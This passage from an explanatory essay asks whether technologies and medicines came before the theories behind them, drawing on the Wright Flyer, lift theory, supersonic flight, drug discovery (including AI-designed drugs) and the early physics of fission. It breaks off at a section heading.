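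The Wrights treated the rest of the machine in the same way. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had written the standard survey of flying machines, warned them that the chains driving the propellers would probably waste 20 per cent of the power. They had allowed for 5 per cent, and a loss of 20 would have used up their whole margin. They hung a chain over a sprocket, loaded both sides with bags of sand, and measured how much extra weight it took to move the chain. The loss was 5 per cent, as they had allowed.

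We can put the Flyer into the lift equation. The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica* lists a wing area of 510 square feet and a loaded weight of 750 pounds. Orville put the airspeed on the first flight at just over 45 feet per second, or 30.7 miles per hour. The wings were set at a little over three degrees, so Lilienthal's coefficient for three degrees, 0.545, is a reasonable one to try. With the old and the corrected values of k, the equation gives:

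0.005 × 510 × 30.7² × 0.545 ≈ 1,310 pounds

0.0033 × 510 × 30.7² × 0.545 ≈ 865 pounds

The calculated lift exceeds the weight by 75 per cent with the old value, but by only 15 per cent with the corrected one. Someone who trusted the first figure could have cut the wing to 292 square feet and still expected to fly. That wing would really have produced about 495 pounds of lift, two-thirds of the weight. Lift equals weight in level flight, so the Flyer's actual lift coefficient must have been about 0.47, somewhat below Lilienthal's. This estimate is approximate because the flight was short and far from steady.

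The lack of theory hurt the Wrights most when it came to stability. They never wrote equations for how an aircraft rotates, so they could not work out what made one stable. They put the small control surface in front of the wings, and the aircraft kept pitching up and down. In 1904 they tried to fix this by moving the engine back. One flight showed that this made the pitching worse, and afterwards they carried as much as 70 pounds of ballast at the front.

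An aircraft's weight has to sit far enough forward for the aircraft to be stable in pitch. When a gust lifts the nose, the wings meet the air at a steeper angle and the lift grows. The extra lift pushes the nose back down if it acts behind the center of gravity, but pushes it up further if it acts ahead. Two British mathematicians, George Bryan and W. E. Williams, published the first correct analysis of stability in 1904, but aircraft builders did not know of it. Culick says that nobody stated the argument this simply until more than thirty years after the Wrights moved their engine.

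### Circulation, the boundary layer and the wing

Aerodynamicists now explain lift with a quantity called circulation. Draw a closed loop in the air around a wing, and at each point take the part of the air's velocity that runs along the loop. Add these up all the way round, counting backward motion as negative. In an undisturbed wind the total is zero. Around a lifting wing the air moves faster above than below, so the total is not zero, and its size is the circulation, written Γ. No parcel of air travels round the wing in a circle. The mathematics treats the flow as a straight stream with a circular one added. Kutta and the Russian scientist Nikolai Joukowski showed that:

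lift per unit length of wing = ρ × V × Γ

where ρ is the density of the air and V the speed of the wing through it. The Flyer makes this concrete. Its weight, spread over two wings each 12.3 metres long, comes to about 136 newtons per metre. At 13.7 metres per second in ordinary air that needs a circulation of about 8 square metres per second. Dividing by the wing's width of just under 2 metres gives the average difference in speed between the air above and below, about 4 metres per second or 9 miles per hour.

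The equation gives the lift only if the circulation, Γ, is known. Kutta assumed that air leaves the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly instead of whipping round it, which happens at only one value of Γ. Culick traces this idea partly to the glider pilot Lilienthal, who had stressed that a good wing has smooth flow at the rear. Lilienthal's measurements therefore contributed to the theory as well as to the Wrights' designs. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had reached much the same picture in the 1890s, but without the mathematics and in writing that few could follow.

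Two pieces of the theory were still missing. Circulation cannot start in a perfect fluid, which is one without internal friction. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl, soon to lead aeronautical research at Göttingen, proposed that friction matters only in a thin *boundary layer* next to the surface, and that the air outside it behaves almost like a perfect fluid. As a wing begins to move, friction stops the air from turning around the sharp rear edge, and a small whirl of air breaks away and stays behind. An equal and opposite circulation remains around the wing.

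Prandtl's wing theory, completed around 1918, accounted for the effect of the wing tips. High-pressure air below a wing leaks round the ends to the low-pressure side and leaves a trail of whirling air behind each tip. These whirls push the air down over the whole wing, which reduces its lift and adds drag. The effect is smaller on long, narrow wings. The theory let designers use measurements from one wing to calculate how a longer or shorter one would perform, whereas the Wrights had to test each new shape. Each wing of their 1901 glider was 22 feet long and 7 feet wide, while each of the Flyer's was 40 feet by 6 and a half. By Prandtl's formula for a single wing, that change alone increases the lift gained per degree of tilt by about a quarter. The Wrights had found the benefit of long wings in their wind tunnel about seventeen years before anyone could calculate it.

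### Why British experts held out

The sociologist David Bloor describes in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011) how the theory was received. The scientists who advised the British government on aircraft were mostly mathematical physicists from Cambridge. They had a different theory, based on Lord Rayleigh's analysis of a tilted plate. In their theory, air breaks away at the front and rear edges of the wing and leaves a wake of dead air behind the wing. This is roughly what happens when a wing tilts so steeply that it stalls, or loses its lift, but not what happens in ordinary flight.

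Even after the British found out that their theory failed, they resisted the German one for more than ten years. The war explains part of this. A review of Bloor's book in *Flying* magazine says that German papers could not reach Britain until after 1918. But *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's description of Bloor's research project, says that the British knew of the German work and found it unattractive and unhelpful. They objected, with reason, that Kutta's calculation assumed a perfect fluid, in which circulation cannot arise. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a real fluid with friction, were known but far too hard to solve for a wing. The Cambridge men thought that a theory that got the right answer from an impossible assumption explained nothing. They also wanted one account that would hold at every angle, including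 the stall, while Prandtl settled for the small range of angles at which aircraft normally fly.

That choice held back wing design. According to Starr's 2011 review of the book, wartime designers outside Germany kept to thin, hollowed wing sections that were weak and inefficient, while circulation theory was already helping to develop better ones. Lanchester sat on the British advisory committee but made no progress there and resigned.

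As late as 1925, Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing lifts, though the question was nearly settled by then. That June, the mathematician Sydney Chapman refereed a note by the physicist Geoffrey Taylor on how lift and circulation are connected. The note accompanied British wind-tunnel measurements of the flow around a wing. Chapman recommended printing it in full, and it appeared in 1926. Hermann Glauert, an English aerodynamicist with a German father, did the most to win over his colleagues.

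LeCun's complaint that researchers abandoned a working method because it lacked proofs fits these years much better than it fits the Wrights. But the British demand for a derivation held up a useful theory, not the airplane. Manufacturers on both sides built tens of thousands of aircraft during the argument.

### Is lift still unexplained?

Engineers can calculate the lift of an unbuilt wing from its shape and the properties of air. Within the normal range of angles, Prandtl's formulas give good answers by hand, and computers now solve the Navier–Stokes equations approximately for whole aircraft. Many popular articles are therefore wrong to claim that we do not understand lift. *Flying*'s reviewer ends with that claim, writing "We do not understand lift; we merely talk about it," but says earlier in the same article that by 1925 the problem had been solved for all practical purposes.

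Part of the confusion comes from a bad explanation that many people learned at school, that air going over the curved top of a wing has further to travel and must speed up to meet the air from below at the rear edge. Nothing makes the two streams meet, and Mathematics Today's *How the Deverill Do They Do That* (2018) describes computer simulations and pulses of smoke in a wind tunnel in which the air on top reaches the rear well before the air below, so it moves even faster than the school explanation requires.

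People also argue over whether a wing flies because the pressure is lower above it or because it pushes air downward. Both explanations are true, and they describe the same force. The pressure differences turn the air downward, and the air pushes back on the wing, as Newton's third law requires. Predicting exactly when and how a wing stalls is still difficult because the flow then becomes turbulent. The theory is less precise here, but pilots have good measurements to rely on.

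### Supersonic flight

Much of the theory of supersonic flight came before anyone flew faster than sound. In 1870 William John Macquorn Rankine derived the equations for a shock wave, a layer thinner than paper across which the pressure and temperature of a gas jump. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach photographed the shock waves around a bullet in 1887, and in 1908 Prandtl and his student Theodor Meyer extended the equations to slanting shocks. None of them was trying to design an aircraft. Anderson notes in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* that engineers had the theory needed to calculate shock waves only five years after the Wrights first flew. In the 1920s Jakob Ackeret, a Swiss engineer who had worked with Prandtl, developed a simple theory of wings in supersonic flow.

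Adolf Busemann, another member of Prandtl's school, presented the idea of the swept wing at a conference in Rome in 1935. Air flowing along the length of a wing has almost no effect on the pressure, so only the part of the speed at right angles to the wing matters. If the wings are swept back 45 degrees, that part is 71 per cent of the aircraft's speed, so at Mach 1, the speed of sound, the wings behave as if they were at Mach 0.71, where drag is still low. Busemann's first version covered only wings for which even the reduced speed was supersonic, and he extended it during the war. According to the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2009), Hubert Ludwieg made the first measurements at Göttingen in late 1939, and they confirmed the theory.

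The Americans who heard the idea of swept wings in Rome forgot it. Robert Jones, an American aerodynamicist, worked it out again during the war and met with disbelief, including from people who had been at the conference. In his memorial essay *Adolf Busemann*, Jones writes that American scientists asked Busemann about swept wings when they reached Germany in 1945. Busemann reminded them of his paper and of a dinner afterwards, at which an Italian colleague had sketched a swept-wing "airplane of the future". Five of the dinner guests were in the room, and they all remembered the dinner but had forgotten the swept wings.

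The theory also had a gap around the speed of sound. It worked at speeds well below and well above that, but between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.2 nobody could solve the equations until the 1970s, when computers could handle them numerically. Until then, engineers had to study that range by experiment. In 1918 two American army engineers, Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, built a fast wind tunnel to study propeller tips, which move much faster than the aircraft. They found that above a certain speed a wing section suddenly lost lift and gained drag, and that thinner sections could go faster before this happened. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs, at the US government's aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, photographed the cause. A shock wave was forming on top of the wing, where the air moves faster than the aircraft, and it made the flow break away from the surface. The laboratory's leading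 theorist, Theodore Theodorsen, called the images an optical illusion.

In November 1941 test pilot Ralph Virden died when he could not pull a P-38 fighter out of a fast dive. Stack worked out that the wing was losing lift, which changed the airflow at the tail and forced the nose down further. He designed a flap under the wing to prevent this.

Chuck Yeager flew the first supersonic aircraft, the rocket-powered Bell X-1, at Mach 1.06 on October 14, 1947. Its builders had given it a body shaped like a machine-gun bullet and thin, straight wings, although theorists had proposed swept wings in 1935. Shock-wave theory was decades old, but no theory yet covered transonic speeds, and no wind tunnel had produced transonic data above Mach 0.85. Swept wings came into general use after the flight, and every modern jet airliner has them.

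## Were medicines used before anyone knew how they worked?

LeCun's list contains no medicines, though medicine has some of the longest gaps between use and explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for 72 years before anyone knew what it did in the body, and pharmacologists still disagree about how ether works. Understanding clearly came first for several important drugs that chemists have designed since the 1970s around a known *mechanism of action*, the biological process through which a medicine has its effect.

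How long a medicine was used before anyone understood it depends on what counts as understanding. By 1932 chemists knew that vitamin C was the substance in citrus that cures scurvy, but researchers needed another thirty years to learn what the body uses it for.

| Treatment | First medical use | Explanation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus for scurvy | 1747 | Vitamin C, 1932; its role in building collagen, 1960s | 185 to the vitamin |
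| Smallpox vaccine | 1796 | Antibodies in the blood, 1890s | About 95 |
| Ether anaesthesia | 1846 | Still incomplete | 180 so far |
| Aspirin | 1899 | Blocks the making of prostaglandins, 1971 | 72 |
| Penicillin | 1941 | Blocks an enzyme that builds bacterial cell walls, 1965 | 24 |
| Lithium for mania | 1949 | Still disputed | 77 so far |
| Chlorpromazine for psychosis | 1952 | Blocks dopamine, proposed 1963, confirmed mid-1970s | 11 to the proposal |

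### Cures without explanations

In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, took twelve sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind did not conclude that the sailors' diet had lacked something. He later recommended boiling the juice down to a syrup, which destroyed much of the vitamin C. The Navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy nearly vanished from its ships.

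Around 1860 the Navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes, assuming that the acid prevented scurvy. It knew from experience that lemon juice worked, but had no way to tell whether a substitute would. Limes are just as acidic, but when researchers tested both juices on animals in 1918, lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as lemon juice. Scurvy returned on polar expeditions, and some doctors began to blame tainted meat instead.

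Edward Jenner's vaccine also began with an observed pattern. Country people knew that dairymaids who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not catch smallpox. In 1796, before anyone knew of viruses or antibodies, Jenner infected a boy with cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed well.

Chemists made the search more systematic in the early twentieth century. According to *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans*, Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues made about 900 compounds and tested them on rabbits infected with syphilis. Compound 606 worked, and by 1910 doctors were using it widely under the name Salvarsan. Researchers found most early antibiotics with a similar test, adding substances to bacteria and recording whether the bacteria grew. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* reports that researchers often worked out a drug's mechanism many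 years after its approval. Penicillin took more than a decade to get from Alexander Fleming's laboratory to a patient, but not because its mechanism was unknown.

Two psychiatric drugs came from ideas that had little to do with how they work. John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that mania came from a poison in the urine. He was injecting guinea pigs with uric acid and used lithium only because it helped the acid dissolve. The animals became placid, so he gave lithium to patients with mania, and they improved. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium blocks but do not agree on which of them matters. Chlorpromazine reached psychiatry after Henri Laborit, a French surgeon, gave it to patients to protect them from surgical shock and noticed how indifferent it made them. In the 1970s, researchers studying chlorpromazine and other antipsychotics found that the more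 tightly a drug binds to one type of dopamine receptor, the smaller the dose patients need. This became the main evidence for the theory that dopamine has a part in psychosis.

Learning how an old drug works can still improve how doctors use it. John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, which help to produce pain, fever and inflammation. Four years later Gerald Roth and Philip Majerus showed that it does this by permanently disabling an enzyme. Platelets, the blood cells that start clots, have no nucleus and cannot make more of the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough to keep them from clumping. Doctors already suspected that aspirin prevented heart attacks, and this mechanism explained why a dose too low to treat a headache could do so.

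### What is settled about anaesthesia

William Morton, a Boston dentist, demonstrated ether anaesthesia to surgeons in October 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a doctor needs. They inferred that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells.

The correlation was sound but did not prove the explanation. According to *Touch, light, wounding*, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found the same pattern in 1984 in a firefly protein with no fat in it, so anaesthetics might instead act by settling into greasy pockets in proteins. *Inhaled Anesthetics* adds that some fat-soluble molecules do not anaesthetise, and that the two mirror-image forms of certain anaesthetics act on receptors with different strengths. Mirror-image molecules dissolve equally well in fat, so solubility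 alone does not easily explain this difference, although it is smaller in living animals than in laboratory preparations.

Researchers know the main target of some injected anaesthetics. *Serotonin and beyond* names the GABA-A receptor, which quiets nerve cells, as the predominant target of propofol and etomidate. Mice with a single changed amino acid in that receptor respond far less to either drug. Ketamine instead blocks the NMDA receptor.

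How ether and the other inhaled anaesthetics work is still unsettled. They affect many ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave nerve cells, and it is unclear which channels matter most in surgery, according to *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*. The fat theory may also be partly right. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* describes evidence that chloroform and isoflurane disturb fatty patches in the membrane, which shifts an enzyme and eventually activates a potassium channel. The fat theory is still the most influential account in pharmacology apart from the protein theories, according to *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia* (Perkins-McVey, 2026).

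Anaesthetists rely on measurements to dose inhaled drugs. Since the 1960s they have compared these drugs by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. They start from that figure and adjust the dose by watching the patient.

### Medicines designed from a mechanism

Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, is the standard early example of a medicine designed from knowledge of how it would work. Physiologists knew that an enzyme called ACE makes a hormone that narrows blood vessels. They also knew that the venom of a Brazilian viper blocks ACE. A compound from the venom lowered patients' blood pressure when injected, but it didn't work as a pill. David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti, at the drug company Squibb, reasoned that ACE must resemble a digestive enzyme whose structure chemists had already mapped. They drew the site where the hormone's raw material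 should fit, and designed a small molecule to fill it and bind to the zinc atom they expected there. They had captopril by 1975, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1981. Nobody saw the structure of human ACE until 2003, so the design relied on the analogy with the digestive enzyme, and researchers already knew from the venom compound that blocking ACE lowered blood pressure.

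Chemists designed HIV protease inhibitors knowing how they expected them to work. Researchers identified the virus in 1983. In 1988 a team disabled one of its enzymes, the protease, and found that the new virus particles could not infect cells. Other researchers mapped the enzyme's structure in 1989. Chemists designed molecules to block it, and the FDA approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in December 1995.

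Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, and the discoveries behind it took four decades. In 1960 researchers noticed an abnormally short chromosome in patients' white blood cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that it had swapped a piece with another chromosome, and by 1985 others had found that the swap fuses two genes into one that makes an overactive enzyme. Chemists at the company that became Novartis then developed a molecule to block that enzyme. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on an adequate dose. The FDA approved the drug in 2001.

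The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 reached patients much faster because most of the necessary knowledge already existed. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had found in 2005 how to alter RNA so that the body would tolerate it, and work on a related virus had shown how to hold its spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and the first regulators authorised a vaccine that December. But this knowledge did not guarantee success. CureVac, a German company, made an mRNA vaccine that targeted the same protein but did not alter the RNA in this way. Its vaccine prevented 48 per cent of cases in its main trial, compared with 95 per cent for the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. Newer variants of the virus explain part of that difference.

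### Three counts that disagree

Famous drugs alone cannot show whether use or understanding more often came first. Three studies have counted drugs systematically, and their figures for the share that came from "target-based" discovery range from 9 to 69 per cent.

In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they think drives the disease, then look for something that acts on it. In phenotypic discovery, they look for a useful effect on cells, animals or patients, and may not learn the target until later, if at all.

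In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008 and found 75 that were "first-in-class", meaning that each worked in a new way. Fifty were small molecules, which chemists can synthesise, and 25 were biologics, mostly antibodies and other proteins. Of the small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic discovery, which tests compounds for their effects on cells or animals, and 17 from target-based discovery, which looks for compounds that act on a chosen molecule. Yet companies had put most of their effort into the target-based approach.

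Jörg Eder and two colleagues at Novartis extended the period to 2013 and reached the opposite result. Of Eder's 113 first-in-class drugs, 78 were target-based and 33 were not, according to *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery*. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents covering 150 years and traced only 9.4 per cent of all approved small-molecule drugs to target-based tests.

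| Study | Drugs counted | What counts as target-based | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony | 50 first-in-class small molecules, 1999–2008 | Small molecules found through a chosen target | 34% |
| Eder and colleagues | 113 first-in-class drugs, 1999–2013 | Small molecules and biologics that began with a target | 69% |
| Sadri | All approved small molecules | Drugs discovered through a target-based test | 9.4% |

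Much of the disagreement between the first two studies comes from how they classify biologics. Swinney and Anthony put them in a separate category, while Eder's team counted them as target-based because an antibody is normally made to bind a particular protein. Applying Eder's rule to Swinney and Anthony's own figures gives 42 target-based drugs against 28, which reverses their main finding.

Among small molecules alone, Eder's team counted 45 target-based drugs and 32 others, so the biologics do not explain the whole difference. Most of the first-in-class drugs in the five extra years were target-based. Eder's team expected this because the tools for working on a chosen protein became good only between about 1985 and 2000, and a target-based drug typically took 20 years from the first relevant publication to approval. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay but saw little sign of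 it in their data, which covered fewer years.

Eder's team also used a stricter definition of phenotypic screening, the testing of many mostly random compounds for an effect, and only eight drugs qualified. Another 25 came from compounds with known effects. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, derives from a plant substance that pharmacologists had known since 1912 to act like nicotine. The heart drug digoxin, which *Zebrafish small molecule screens* traces to a foxglove remedy for dropsy, is an older example.

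Sadri's figure is so low mainly because it covers every approved small molecule, including the many that chemists found before target-based tests existed. It shows how these drugs were discovered, but it is a poor guide to how well target-based discovery works now. Sadri also argues that even target-based drugs often work partly by acting on molecules other than their intended targets. Santos, Ursu and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*, also found that the literature often defines targets poorly.

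The studies' counts of drugs with unclear or unknown mechanisms better indicate how many drugs doctors used before anyone knew how they worked, which none of these shares measures. Swinney and Anthony's list, reproduced in the Italian lecture slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?*, gives the molecular mechanism of nine of the 28 phenotypic drugs as "unknown", including that of levetiracetam, a widely used epilepsy drug. Eder's team found the mechanism unclear or unknown for nine of its 113 drugs, or 8 per cent. So doctors still use unexplained drugs, but most new kinds of drug now arrive with at least a partial explanation.

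Knowing the target narrows the search, but chemists still have to find a molecule that works, often by trial and error. Of Eder's 45 target-based small molecules, 21 came from screening collections of compounds against the target, 18 from modifying known compounds, and only six from rational design. Targets are most useful once another drug has proved that they matter. In the period Swinney and Anthony studied, 83 of the 164 "follower" drugs, which worked in ways already known, were target-based and only 30 were phenotypic.

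### Drugs found or designed with AI

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two large trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

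Zasocitinib fits the pattern of a follower drug. It blocks the enzyme TYK2, and BioPharma Dive notes that a rival TYK2 drug won approval in 2022. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation and machine learning together to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The company's head of research told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The software helped choose a molecule for a mechanism people already knew.

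AI played a larger part in rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The software proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the software generated molecules shaped to bond with a particular part of TNIK and fill the pocket behind it. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. That is promising, but each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients. A trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are not due until 2029.

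Researchers can also use AI to find a drug without proposing a mechanism. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a neural network that was trained to predict which molecules kill bacteria and then used to identify an antibiotic, halicin, in large collections of compounds. This is Ehrlich's method with most of the testing done by prediction. Researchers investigated how halicin works only after the network had selected it. The explanation may now come sooner. In 2025 scientists at McMaster University and MIT used another AI model to predict which bacterial proteins the new antibiotic enterololin attacks, and laboratory experiments supported the prediction.

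### How trials take the place of theory

A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing why. Researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If one group does much better, the drug is the likely reason.

Britain's Medical Research Council ran one of the first modern clinical trials, which tested streptomycin against tuberculosis, and published the results in 1948. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred trials. The trial gave strong evidence that streptomycin worked before anyone knew how it killed bacteria.

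Regulators now require tests in stages, which limits how many people an unsafe drug can harm. After animal tests, researchers typically give the drug to between 20 and 100 people in Phase 1 to check safety and dose. They test it on up to several hundred patients in Phase 2 and compare it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients in Phase 3. The FDA does not require the drug's mechanism to be known, but if it is unknown, the label must include a statement to that effect.

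Trials have also shown theories to be wrong. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. A large American trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo. The drugs suppressed the beats, but after about ten months 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

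Such failures are common. By the FDA's general figures, about 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass Phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials succeed. Most of the failures had a theory behind them, since a developer without a proposed mechanism will "lose all credibility", according to *measuring drug target success*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

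### What trials can miss

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. It was good at making people sleep and very hard to overdose on, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to malformed limbs. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, did not know the drug's mechanism either, but she had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works, as well as that it is safe.

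A randomised trial of thalidomide in adults with insomnia would probably have succeeded. The drug damages embryos during roughly two weeks early in pregnancy, so a trial without pregnant women could not have revealed this harm. Animal tests could also have missed it, because rats and mice are largely resistant, though rabbits are not. Regulators now normally expect tests on pregnant animals of two species, including a non-rodent.

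A trial can miss rare harms even when it includes the right people. If a harm strikes a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore cannot rule out a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. This is one reason regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

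No one knew how thalidomide worked until 53 years after it went on sale. In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and their colleagues in Japan attached the drug to magnetic beads, mixed them with the contents of human cells, and found that a protein called cereblon stuck to the drug. Cereblon helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. When the team gave zebrafish a version of cereblon that thalidomide could not bind to, the drug did much less damage to their fins. In 2018 two other groups showed that thalidomide acts through cereblon to destroy a protein that embryos need to form limbs.

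By then, thalidomide had returned to use. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it as a sedative to leprosy patients with painful skin inflammation, and the inflammation cleared. The FDA approved it for that condition in 1998, with strict controls to prevent use in pregnancy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Both approvals came before anyone had found cereblon. Drug companies now design molecules that use cereblon to destroy proteins involved in disease.

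## Which breakthroughs were predicted by theory before they were built?

The chemists who designed captopril and imatinib knew what they wanted to block before they had a drug. Physicists have sometimes predicted more, describing a machine and calculating its rough size years before anyone could build it. The atomic bomb, Gelman's example, is the best-known case. Its designers worked from theory, but that theory rested on a discovery that chemists made by experiment and no physicist had predicted.

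### Szilard's idea and the discovery of fission

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and so on. In 1934 he applied for a patent that included the idea of a critical size, above which the material would explode. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

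Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, and no theory could predict it. He considered beryllium and tested indium, without success. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent.

That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. They expected to find elements close to uranium in weight, but their tests kept showing barium, which has 56 protons to uranium's 92. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium in 1934 and thought it had made elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the uranium nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Nobody followed up on her suggestion, partly because every known nuclear reaction chipped off only a small fragment.

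Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist and former colleague who had fled to Sweden. Over the Christmas holidays, she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what had happened, according to Reed (2025) in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension and pushed apart by the electric repulsion between its protons. In uranium the two nearly balance, so an extra neutron can set the drop wobbling until it narrows in the middle and splits. The halves fly apart with about 200 million electron volts of energy, tens of millions of times what an atom releases when it burns. Meitner checked this figure against the masses of the nuclei. The two fragments together weigh less than the original by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which by Einstein's E = mc² is equivalent to the same 200 million electron volts.

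Physicists explained fission within days because they already had the liquid-drop model, the table of nuclear masses and Einstein's equation. They could have calculated years earlier that splitting a uranium nucleus would release energy, but they had no reason to try until Hahn and Strassmann found the barium. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had also found that each fission releases more than one neutron. Szilard, who worked on one of the New York experiments, finally had an element that might sustain the chain reaction he had envisioned.

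### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Most physicists still doubted that anyone could make a bomb. Ordinary uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide, far too much for an aircraft to carry.

That autumn Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass of a pure material that fast neutrons can split, but he put no numbers into it. *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* judges the formula accurate and general, but doubts that earlier attention to it would have produced an earlier weapon, since Peierls had no measured values and had not considered pure uranium-235. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued that this rare isotope was responsible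 for fission by slow neutrons. Around February 1940 Frisch, by then also in Birmingham, asked Peierls what would happen with a large lump of it.

*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) explained to the British government why a lump of uranium-235 must exceed a certain size to sustain a chain reaction. A neutron inside the lump either hits a nucleus or escapes through the surface. Doubling the radius gives the lump eight times the volume to produce neutrons in, but only four times the surface to lose them through. Above a critical radius, fission produces neutrons faster than they escape, so their number grows.

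That radius depends on how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, a distance that physicists call the mean free path:

λ = 1/(n × σ)

Here n is the number of nuclei in each cubic centimetre, and σ is the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which makes n about 3.84 × 10²². They knew of no measurement of σ for fast neutrons in uranium-235. They argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission, and assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres, or 10 barns in the unit physicists use. So:

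λ = 1/(3.84 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, Peierls's formula gives a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres, which is 0.8 of the average distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus. A uranium-235 sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams. Frisch and Peierls suggested a bomb of about one kilogram.

They also showed why a bomb had to use fast neutrons. A fast neutron takes about 2.6 billionths of a second to reach the next nucleus, so the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 2.7 every 4 billionths of a second. After about 56 such steps, or less than a quarter of a millionth of a second, a single neutron would have multiplied into enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. With neutrons slowed by water, the same growth would take more than five thousandths of a second. The uranium would blow itself apart long before then, with little more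 force than ordinary explosive.

### How wrong the estimate was

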